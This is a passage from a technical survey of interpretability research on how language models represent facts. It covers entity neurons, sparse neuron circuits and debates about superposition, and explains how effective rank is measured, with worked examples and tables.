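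The other models also had candidate neurons in their early layers, but the effects were weaker and less consistent. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly the same neurons, while the causal evidence was weaker in the newer Qwen3-8B. Yona and colleagues suggest that the make-up of Qwen2.5's training data could explain why it gave the strongest results, but they didn't test this. Their scoring method may also contribute, because it ranks neurons one at a time and, as they acknowledge, would work poorly in a model that identifies subjects through groups of neurons.

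Even a perfect entity cell would not contain the facts about its subject. The Obama cell writes the same vector, varying only in strength and sign, whether the question is about Obama's spouse or birthplace. The relation has to come from the question, and "Michelle" or "Hawaii" has to come from other parts of the model. Yona and colleagues therefore describe the cells as access points to distributed factual circuits.

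This also makes their results easier to reconcile with the nine Michael Jordan facts. A model could use one neuron to identify Jordan and different neurons to recall each fact. The 2023 experiments might have missed the neuron that identifies him, because they tested only layers 2 to 6 and one person, in a different model.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that can reproduce a particular behaviour when the rest of the network is set to its average activity. Researchers usually build circuits from SAE features because they assume that circuits made of neurons would be far larger. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this assumption came partly from how earlier studies made the comparison.

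Their main test was grammatical. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". If m is the model's preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference in scores, then a circuit's faithfulness is

[m(circuit) − m(everything averaged)] / [m(full model) − m(everything averaged)]

A value of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the preference. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to 1, making them as small and faithful as circuits built from SAE features. Earlier studies had used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which required circuits about a hundred times larger than those built from the neurons' activations. They had also mostly scored units with integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models and is the method behind knowledge neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinear step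 as a fixed multiplier for a given input.

They also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that 257 neurons passed their threshold for influence on the answer. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Five of the six could change the model's top answer.

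One neuron in the "say a capital" group, in layer 23, influenced the model's answers across 50 questions of this kind. Changing its activation could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is a strong effect for a single neuron, but the same neuron is used for many states, so it can't supply the specific fact that the capital of Texas is Austin.

In this research, "sparse" means a few hundred neurons out of nearly 460,000. That is compatible with co-activation, because a pattern can involve hundreds of neurons and still leave out nearly all the others. The researchers chose the 23 neurons for their descriptions, which makes the circuit look more readable than it is as a whole. Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

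### How many neurons does a model need?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the broadest case for single neurons. It argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that networks pack many features into overlapping directions. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the essay calls each sign a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

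On this view, many of a neuron's responses that seem unrelated are extensions of its original role. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Another responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one treats as a single job.

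In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts chosen by the router to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used these descriptions to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

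Factual recall can be seriously damaged even when a model's average loss rises only slightly. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and one token in a hundred depends on recalling a fact. A 2.9% rise adds an average of 0.058 per token. If the whole rise came from the factual tokens, their loss would increase by 5.8, making the right answers about 330 times less likely. Nothing suggests that the damage was so concentrated, but only a test on factual questions could rule it out.

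inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, they found how many neurons it had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which in Gemma 3 fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed went up.

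| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The reply also questions the original figure of 7.8%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. Counting that expert's neurons, Goodfire had kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

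Expert neurons may look selective partly because of how the router sorts tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. They haven't run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, and they note that that model's router depends much less on which token it receives.

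For the co-activation claim, the number of neurons that stay active matters more than the share. Even under Goodfire's stricter pruning of weak activations, 320 expert neurons per layer remain active for each token, which leaves plenty that could act together. These neurons support everything the model does at that point, including grammar and style, so 320 is not an estimate of how many neurons a fact needs.

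### Distributed but readable

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) addresses factual recall more directly. Shone and Dunlap carried out the study in Anthropic's Fellows Program and published it on 23 November 2026. It revisits three common objections to studying neurons: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. For the last objection, they cite *Fact Finding*, among other work.

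They look at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automated description based only on what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

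The neuron's sign is also easy to misread. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it subtracts its output vector. A researcher who read the vector without checking the sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a different standard from responding to only one kind of input, which the "John" neuron clearly fails. It is also a generous standard, since the neuron's two Johns, a piece of software and an evangelist, share only a word. That fits Niu and colleagues' view that MLP weights hold regularities about words rather than knowledge, at least for this neuron.

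Shone and Dunlap answered the objection about layers by moving neurons' outputs from one layer to another. They found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This would let neurons at different depths add to the same signal in the residual stream, so losing a few needn't change the answer. It could also help explain why ROME can insert a fact at so many layers.

Shone and Dunlap's most important result here is that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and they formed several paths to the answer. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still interpretable.

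Facts usually depend on groups of neurons, since many neurons have to be changed, but this does not mean that the neurons have a joint effect. Suppose that ten neurons each add 1 to the score for "John", and that the score for "Mark" is 6.5. Silencing three neurons leaves "John" ahead by 7 to 6.5, and silencing a fourth puts "Mark" ahead. No single neuron is necessary, but each favours the right answer by itself. The result would be the same if all ten served only this fact, although the "John" neuron shows that at least some neurons serve more than one.

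The readable neurons do help identify the kind of distributed code. If the neurons behind a real fact mostly represent related concepts, the code is closer to composition, in Olah's sense, than to the six-country code. That would make the pattern much easier to understand than Nanda and colleagues expected.

However, the two studies may concern different stages of recall. The "John" neuron is near the end of a 32-layer model, where a neuron can act almost directly on the next word. *Fact Finding* studied the early layers, where the model first identifies whom a name refers to. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar difference between early and late layers using transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP block with sparse features. Many of these features were close copies of single neurons. In late layers, such copies accounted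 for more than half of all feature activity, but in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B they accounted for almost none.

They also tested 1,500 two-word phrases in which the combination of words matters, as it does in a full name. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself. The best single neurons in dense models almost never did, though those in a newer mixture-of-experts model did so for 20.1%. Single neurons may therefore be a good guide to what a model is about to output but a poorer guide to how it recognises a specific name, although the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are exceptions.

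### Which part of a fact does a neuron identify?

Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish neurons that have a clear meaning from neurons that store a whole fact. The best-understood neurons each identify only a fact's subject, relation or object.

| Neuron | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Obama cell | Subject | Which fact about Obama the question asks for |
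| "Say a capital" neuron | Relation | Which state's capital to name |
| Baseball neuron | Object | Which athletes play baseball |
| "John" neuron | Object | Which questions have "John" as their answer |

The co-activation claim is that no single neuron identifies the fact, which still allows individual neurons to be meaningful. All four neurons are consistent with this, but they count against the stronger view that individual neurons in a distributed code can't be understood. Entity cells go further, suggesting that one neuron can be enough for the subject's part of the pattern, at least for well-known subjects in one model.

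If a single neuron held the whole fact of who Obama's spouse is, silencing it would stop the model from naming her, but not from naming Obama's birthplace or other people's spouses. Shone and Dunlap found that facts *usually* require changes to many neurons, so some facts may not. Even if silencing one neuron removed only one fact, a researcher would still have to rule out the possibility that the neuron only carries the answer from somewhere else.

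The same distinction applies to attempts to make a model forget. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A method can stop a model from expressing a fact by blocking the routes to the answer, while leaving most of the weights that store the fact intact.

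## How is the effective rank of a set of activations measured?

The low-rank claim is about how many dimensions the activations for many facts fill, and that number depends heavily on the measurement method. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) measured the effective rank of activations in a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, whose residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. The results ranged from 1.06 to 782, depending on the formula and on how Wang prepared the activations.

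### From activations to singular values

Suppose we give a model n factual prompts and record the activations of the same d units each time, such as the neurons of one MLP block at the last token of the subject. Stacking the n activation vectors as rows gives an n × d matrix A.

For any unit vector v, Av lists how far each row of A extends along v. The first singular value, σ₁, is the greatest length Av can have. The second, σ₂, is the greatest length Av can have when v is perpendicular to the direction that gives σ₁, and so on. If we first subtract the average row from every row, σᵢ²/n is the variance of the activations along the i-th direction. These variances are the eigenvalues λᵢ of the covariance matrix, and the directions are the principal components.

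The ordinary rank of A is the number of nonzero singular values. It is not very informative for real activations, because even slight noise in every direction gives A the maximum possible rank. Researchers therefore use measures of effective rank that give weak directions less weight.

### One spectrum, several counts

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, divide each singular value by the sum of all of them and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

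pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. If one singular value is much larger than the others, the effective rank is close to 1. It never exceeds the ordinary rank, and it stays the same if we rotate the axes or multiply the matrix by a nonzero constant. Del Giudice (2020) describes such measures as the equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance.

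A matrix with singular values 10, 5, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 2.73. The values add up to 17, so their shares of the total are 0.588, 0.294, 0.059 and 0.059. The entropy of these shares is 1.005, and the effective rank is e^1.005.

The participation ratio uses the squares of the singular values, here 100, 25, 1 and 1:

participation ratio = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ² = 127² / 10,627 = 1.52

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb from earlier work. If the participation ratio is 20, for example, the 20 strongest components typically explain 70% to 80% of the variance.

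The stable rank compares the total with the strongest direction alone:

stable rank = Σᵢ σᵢ² / σ₁² = 127 / 100 = 1.27

Researchers also count how many components it takes to reach a chosen share of the variance. In this example, the first two components hold 125/127 of the variance, or about 98.4%, so two are enough to reach 95% but three are needed for 99%.

The stable rank is never larger than the participation ratio, which is never larger than the effective rank. Squaring gives large singular values more weight, and the stable rank depends most heavily on the largest one.

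Some papers use "effective rank" for measures other than Roy and Vetterli's. *Layer-wise dynamic rank for compressing large language models* (2025) squares the singular values before computing the entropy, which would give 1.79 in the example above. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) quotes the original formula but applies it to the covariance matrix of the activations, which also amounts to squaring the singular values. *Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026) uses the name for the participation ratio.

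These measures can give very different results. After ordinary fine-tuning, the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B had an effective rank of 813 by the original formula with the mean removed, but only 175 by the version with squares. Reaching 95% of the variance took 690 components. The activations seem to fill most of the layer's 1,024 dimensions by the first measure, but only about a sixth of them by the second.

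*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) states that effective rank is a lower bound on the version with squares. That is true of the participation ratio and the stable rank, but Roy and Vetterli's measure is an upper bound, here 2.73 compared with 1.79 for the version with squares.

Some studies apply these formulas to weights instead of activations. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026), for example, uses effective rank and stable rank to describe weight matrices. A full-rank weight matrix can still produce activations that span only two dimensions, so a result about weights doesn't show whether activations have low rank.

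### The rank of the four-neuron code

Suppose each of six countries activates a different pair of four neurons. These activations form a matrix A with six rows and four columns. The diagonal entries of AᵀA are 3 because each neuron fires for three countries, and the other entries are 1 because any two neurons fire together for one country. The eigenvalues of AᵀA are 6, 2, 2 and 2, and their square roots are the singular values of A.

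| Measure | Singular values 10, 5, 1, 1 | Six-country code | Six-country code, mean removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Effective rank | 2.73 | 3.87 | 3 |
| Effective rank from squares | 1.79 | 3.46 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 1.52 | 3 | 3 |
| Stable rank | 1.27 | 2 | 3 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 2 | 4 | 3 |

In the strongest direction, all four neurons rise together. This direction doesn't distinguish the countries, because each country activates exactly two neurons. Subtracting the mean removes it and leaves three equally strong directions, so every measure of effective rank gives 3.

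This distributed code has an effective rank of 3.87, close to the maximum of 4 for four neurons, so a distributed code does not necessarily have low rank.

### Means, outliers and rescaling

A shared offset can make activations look low-rank. Suppose the vectors for many facts vary equally in 100 directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and every vector also contains the same offset of length 100. Without centring, the effective rank is about 20 and the participation ratio is 1.02. Subtracting the mean raises both to 100. The offset can't be used to tell one fact from another, so a test of the low-rank claim should remove it.

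Massive activations remain a problem after centring. These are extremely large values that appear in a few dimensions at a few tokens, most often the first. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one such token is enough to make a matrix look almost one-dimensional. If the large row has squared length M, it contributes M to the total along its own direction, and the other rows can only add to this, so σ₁² is at least M. For example, if the first vector in a text of 500 tokens has length 100 and the others have length 1, M is 10,000 and the squared lengths of the other rows add up to 499. The first direction then holds at least 95% of the total.

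They also tested this in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first MLP block adds at the first token. The entropy of the squared singular values then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 in the middle layers instead of dropping to 0.02, so the apparent collapse of the whole representation had come from that one token.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, even with the mean removed. Leaving out the first token reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it remained at 99.7%. Researchers studying facts normally record activations at one later token per prompt, which avoids much of the problem. But if a prompt begins with the subject's name, the outlier may fall on the token they want to measure.

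Another remedy is to rescale every token's vector to the same length. At the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, this raised the squared version of effective rank from 1.06 to 309. Roy and Vetterli's version was less sensitive to the outlier. It rose from 120 to 718 without centring, and reached the 782 mentioned above with centring as well. Rescaling tokens is fairly easy to justify, because most transformers normalise the residual stream before each block reads it. Wang avoids the different operation of rescaling each dimension to equal variance, because differences in variance between dimensions are part of what the measure should detect.

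### What the rows represent

Even with the same formula, the effective rank depends on what each row of the matrix represents. Skean and colleagues distinguish the spread of tokens within one prompt from the spread of averages across prompts. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses ten sampled answers to a single question as the rows, and takes a high effective rank as a sign that the model is unsure. Testing the low-rank claim requires one row per fact, because the claim is about how activations differ between facts.

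Averaging singular values or effective ranks over separate matrices doesn't show whether the matrices use the same directions, because singular values measure only how strong each direction is. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) computes a list of singular values for each example, averages the lists and takes the effective rank of the result. This can differ from the average of the examples' effective ranks. If one example has singular values 1 and 0 and another has 1 and 1, their effective ranks are 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5. Their averaged list is 1 and 0.5, which has an effective rank of 1.89.

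Effective rank also depends on the layer and token position. In Qwen3-0.6B, the squared version of effective rank was 1.06 at the middle layer and 193 at the last layer, both without rescaling. MLP neurons and the block's output can also have different effective ranks, because some of the neurons' activity never reaches the output.

The choice of facts also limits the measured rank. If 1,500 athletes play only three sports, activations that encode only the sport take three values, which span at most two dimensions once we subtract the mean. A low rank near the end of such a prompt could therefore reflect the small number of possible answers rather than how the model stores facts about people.

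### How many prompts are enough?

Fifty prompts can't produce a rank above 50, or above 49 once we subtract the mean, because the centred rows must add up to zero. The effective rank can fall well short of its true value long before it reaches this limit. Amin (2026), in *Structure is in the zoom*, derives a formula for the participation ratio that n random samples would show if the true value were D and the activations followed a normal distribution:

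measured value ≈ D(n − 1) / (D + n)

| True participation ratio | 50 prompts | 500 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 19 | 20 |
| 200 | 39 | 143 | 192 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 333 | 833 |

With 50 prompts, true effective ranks of 200 and 1,000 give almost the same estimate. Comparing 50 factual prompts with 5,000 ordinary sentences would make the facts seem low-rank even if they weren't.

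The usual calculation of the participation ratio is biased because it includes products of a prompt's activity with itself. Chun and colleagues correct this by averaging only over products that involve different prompts. They tested the correction on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low, while the corrected one stayed close to its value for the full set. The correction doesn't apply to Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, but researchers can add prompts until that measure levels off, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) did in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They settled on 10 million activation vectors, though few studies of facts could collect that many separate facts.

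Dividing by the number of dimensions can introduce another bias. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models have a lower effective rank relative to the width of their MLP activations. Such a ratio could fall simply because the number of sampled tokens didn't grow with the width. A sample of 1,000 tokens can span at most 25% of 4,000 dimensions, and about 6% of 16,000.

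Researchers choose the number of factors in a factorisation, as Shafran and colleagues did with their 100 groups of neurons, so that number isn't a measured rank. To learn about the rank, we would have to vary the number of factors and measure how much of the activity each factorisation leaves out. Keeping the k largest singular values gives the smallest possible error with k factors. If the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 1, keeping the largest two leaves out 2/127, or 1.6%, of the sum of the squared values. Methods that also require the factors to be sparse or nonnegative may need more factors than the activations have dimensions.

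### Variance and use

All these measures describe how activity is spread across directions, but a model may depend on directions in which its activity hardly varies. Suppose one neuron varies with a standard deviation of 10 and has no effect on the answer, while a second is either +0.1 or −0.1 and its sign determines whether the answer is "Paris" or "Rome". The first neuron accounts for 99.99% of the variance and the effective rank is 1.06, yet without the second neuron the model would choose between the two answers no better than chance.

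*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) found a similar effect in GPT-2 by keeping only the directions with the most variance in blocks 3 to 8. Salfati measured the damage with perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss, which is lower for a better model.

| Directions kept, out of 768 | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
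| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Eight directions hold nearly all the variance in GPT-2's activations, but the model barely works when its activations are limited to those eight. Massive activations probably explain much of why variance is such a poor guide here, since Delisle and Tan found that a single direction held 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer. That direction alone can meet a 95% threshold without capturing any of the differences between ordinary words. The test also used general text, so it doesn't show how many directions GPT-2 needs for facts.

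Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token. After "She poured the milk into the", a model may give high scores to both "cup" and "glass". Raising both scores equally doesn't affect the choice between them, but slightly changing their difference can reverse it. Xu changed the final vector along the 5% of directions that this matrix amplifies least, and compared the result with random changes of the same length. In all ten models, the changes along these weak directions moved the scores less overall than the random changes did, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

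The effect was uneven, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu ranked directions by how strongly the output matrix amplifies them, rather than by the variance of the activations along them. Under either measure, a direction with a small value isn't necessarily safe to discard.

Conversely, some directions vary a lot but have no effect, like the disconnected directions that Makelov and colleagues described. A change in rank also doesn't show whether a model has become better or worse. When Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B repeatedly on the same eight examples, its loss on other text was 75% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, while the squared version of effective rank nearly doubled, from 175 to 329.

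Wang, Ge and colleagues measured how widely activations in Llama-3.1-8B spread across directions on general text, and separately how many of those directions the model used. They centred the activations and left out extreme outliers. In a middle layer, the residual stream had an effective rank of about 90% of its dimensions, and the model needed the strongest 96.9% of directions to undo 99% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the activations. For attention outputs, the effective rank was about 60%, but the strongest 39.1% of directions were enough. Effective rank was therefore a reasonable guide to how many directions the model used in the residual stream, but a poor one for attention outputs.

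### A protocol for facts

A fair test of the low-rank claim would use several thousand facts that the model recalls, covering many subjects, relations and answers. It would record one vector per fact at a stated layer and token, subtract the mean, and report the results with and without any outliers. Reporting both the effective rank and the participation ratio would show how much the result depends on the strongest directions.

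The measured rank should be compared with the rank of equally large sets of prompts that don't call for a fact. One set could keep the subjects but drop the question, as in "My friend from France is". This comparison works best for activations at the end of the prompt, because a model may retrieve much of what it knows about France as soon as it reads the name. For activations at the subject itself, a better control would be the original question with invented countries whose names have the same number of tokens as the real ones. If all the sets have a similar rank, the low rank comes from the layer or the wording, not from factual recall.

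Shuffling shows how much of the result comes from neurons being active together. Shuffling each neuron's activations separately across prompts preserves its mean and variance but removes its relationship with the other neurons. In the six-country code, with many prompts per country, this would raise the centred effective rank from 3 to about 4. A second shuffle tests whether facts with the same relation share dimensions. Researchers could follow Amin's approach to mouse brain recordings and compare the rank for all the capitals with the rank for random sets of facts of the same size, then repeat the comparison with the relation labels shuffled.

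The last test is whether the model still answers correctly when we keep only some of the directions. We would find the k directions with the most variance in the activations for half of the facts. For the other half, we would subtract the mean, project the activations onto those directions, add the mean back, and run the rest of the model. We need separate halves because 500 directions fitted to 500 vectors can reproduce them exactly, whatever their structure. We would then raise k until the model recovers nearly all of its correct answers. That many directions is enough when we choose them by variance, but fewer might be enough if we chose them by their effect on the answer. Keeping k random directions instead would show whether the choice matters at all.

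With k set to zero, every fact has the same average vector at that point, so the model should fail. If it still answers correctly, the information is reaching the output by another route, and the test can't measure how many directions the fact needs.

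## How low is the effective rank of factual representations?

Nobody appears to have published a figure that directly answers this question. Getting one would require comparing the effective rank of activations for a large, varied set of facts with the rank for matched prompts that don't call for a fact. Researchers have instead looked for low-dimensional structure in five different objects, and finding few dimensions in one doesn't imply there are few in another.

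| What researchers examined | What a low count would mean |
|---|---|
| Vectors for one fact in many wordings | The wording makes little difference |
| Vectors for many subjects of one relation | The subjects differ in few ways |
| The map from a subject's vector to the answer | The answer depends on few directions of that vector |
| Weight matrices | A block reads or writes few directions |
| Vectors for questions about facts stated in the prompt | The model keeps track of the listed facts in few dimensions |

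For example, a thousand equally long vectors at right angles to each other, one for each fact, have an effective rank of 1,000. If the wording made no difference, the vectors for twenty wordings of one of those facts would have an effective rank of 1. The low-rank claim is about many facts, so the work on many subjects of one relation is most directly relevant.

### Known and invented names

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, came closest to a matched comparison. Brzezinka gave four Polish language models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, the prompt "Who is X? Answer in one sentence" (in Polish) for 42 famous athletes and 42 invented ones. For each prompt, Brzezinka computed the effective rank of the stacked token vectors at every layer and tested how well it separated famous names from invented ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation,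 the best layer scored 0.94 in one model but only 0.67 to 0.74 in the other three.

Those lower scores may have little to do with knowledge. The invented names tended to be slightly longer, and the number of tokens in a name alone scored 0.68 in the two smaller models and 0.61 in the two larger ones. A longer name adds rows to the matrix, which can raise its effective rank. Choosing the best of dozens of layers also inflates the score. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels, the better of two other measures still reached about 0.70 in one trial out of twenty. The scores also count separation in either direction, so they don't show whether familiar names have a higher or lower rank.

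One of those other measures scored 0.91 to 0.98. It is based on how many neurons in an MLP block share the activity at a single token:

effective number of neurons = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ², where pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

Fifty equally active neurons give a count of 50. The count measures how widely one vector spreads over the neurons, so it is relevant to co-activation but not to rank. In these models, familiarity with a name was more consistently related to the number of neurons active together than to the prompt's effective rank.

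Researchers have also used effective rank to detect wrong answers. Wang and colleagues measured it across ten sampled answers to the same question, and it scored 0.70 to 0.86 at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in three models. A low rank here mainly means that the ten answers agree, which they can do even when they are wrong. Wang and colleagues also judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a related measure promising by that kind of standard, but not consistently related to error rates under standards closer to human judgement.

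### One fact in many wordings

In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B for the atomic numbers of the first 50 chemical elements, using 11 wordings for each, and mapped the 550 last-token vectors in two dimensions. In the first layer, prompts clustered by wording, regardless of element. By layer 50 of 80, the 11 wordings for each element formed a small cluster, and these clusters were themselves grouped. In the last layer, the wordings for each element were still close together but differed more clearly.

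So the wording matters less in the middle of the model than at the start. The map doesn't show how many dimensions the remaining differences fill, because it was made with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbours together and can distort larger distances. Lei and Cooper didn't compute a rank, and with 11 wordings it couldn't have exceeded 10 after subtracting the mean.

### Many subjects of one relation

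In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied facts whose answers are numbers, such as the year Karl Popper was born. For each of six properties, they asked Llama 2 13B about 1,000 well-known people or places and recorded the vector at the last token of each name. They then looked for directions in these vectors that predicted the model's answers.

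Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most closely with the answer, one at a time. Principal components were a poor tool for this because the directions with the most variance may not have anything to do with birth years. Seven partial least squares components explained 91% of the variance in the birth years the model gave. In all the models they tested, two to six components were generally enough to reach 95% of the best achievable fit. The method failed when they shuffled the answers or used random vectors, so the result isn't an artefact of having many dimensions to choose from.

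Heinzerling and Inui measured how few directions are needed to predict one property, so their figure of two to six is not the rank of the activations. A linear formula that predicts one number uses only one direction of the vector, however many components went into building the formula. Suppose the vectors for 1,000 people vary equally in 300 directions and birth year is one of them. A single direction then predicts the year perfectly, even though the effective rank is 300. A small number of predictive directions therefore doesn't determine how many dimensions the vectors fill.

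To test whether the model uses these directions, they also shifted the vectors of 100 other subjects along them in 80 steps and checked whether the answers rose or fell accordingly. The rank correlation between the shift and the answer was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.55 for longitude. Dormant pathways could account for some of this effect, although Makelov and colleagues consider them less of a problem in the residual stream.

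Shifting one property often changed others too. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the rest. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since someone born a century later should also die later. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the 7B model may also have a general direction for "larger" and "smaller", which it converts into years or metres depending on the question. The gap between the two correlations was wider in the 13B model, which may have more directions specific to each property. If properties share directions, their combined rank is lower than the sum of their separate ranks.

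Lei and Cooper found a similar overlap among the properties of chemical elements. They trained linear probes to predict an element's group (its column in the periodic table) from the model's activations. In the early and middle layers, the probes did equally well on prompts about the group and prompts about the atomic number. In later layers, they did much worse on the atomic-number prompts. The middle layers therefore carry information beyond the requested property, much as in the subject enrichment that Geva and colleagues described. This is a special case, however, because an element's atomic number determines its group.

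Lei and Cooper also tried to construct an element's vector from three numbers: its atomic number, and the cosine and sine of an angle that goes once around a circle over the 18 groups. These numbers trace a spiral as the atomic number increases. To predict the vector, they learned how the spiral relates to the activations for the other elements. They then inserted the predicted vector at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 70B, in a prompt that named no element. More than 70% of the resulting atomic numbers were within 2 of the correct one. Random guesses from 1 to 50 would be that close about 10% of the time, and scrambled versions of the spiral did poorly.

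Three linear dimensions were therefore enough to get the answer roughly right. One number specifies a position on a spiral, but the spiral itself can span three linear dimensions. The same difference complicates the published estimates that Heinzerling and Inui cite, which put the intrinsic dimension of several models' activations at about 10 to 70. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on a curved surface, and a surface with few coordinates can curve through many linear dimensions and so have a much higher effective rank.

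### From subject to answer

Another approach is to study what the model does with the subjects' vectors rather than how they differ. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, compare recall to evaluating a function, with the subject as input, the relation as the function and the object as output. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, they found that information about the subject and the relation was mostly at their respective tokens, whichever came first in the prompt. They didn't measure how many dimensions the function uses.

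Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the function is approximately linear. Let s be the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and let o be the final vector, from which the model reads its answer. For a fixed relation, the model computes o = F(s) through many nonlinear steps. Near one subject s₀, we can approximate F by a straight-line formula:

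F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

W is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each coordinate of o changes when we slightly change each coordinate of s. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and the constant term over eight examples of a relation, such as musicians and their instruments. They also multiplied W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J), because the slope at a single point underestimates the change between subjects. They then applied the formula to new subjects and counted how often its top answer matched the model's own.

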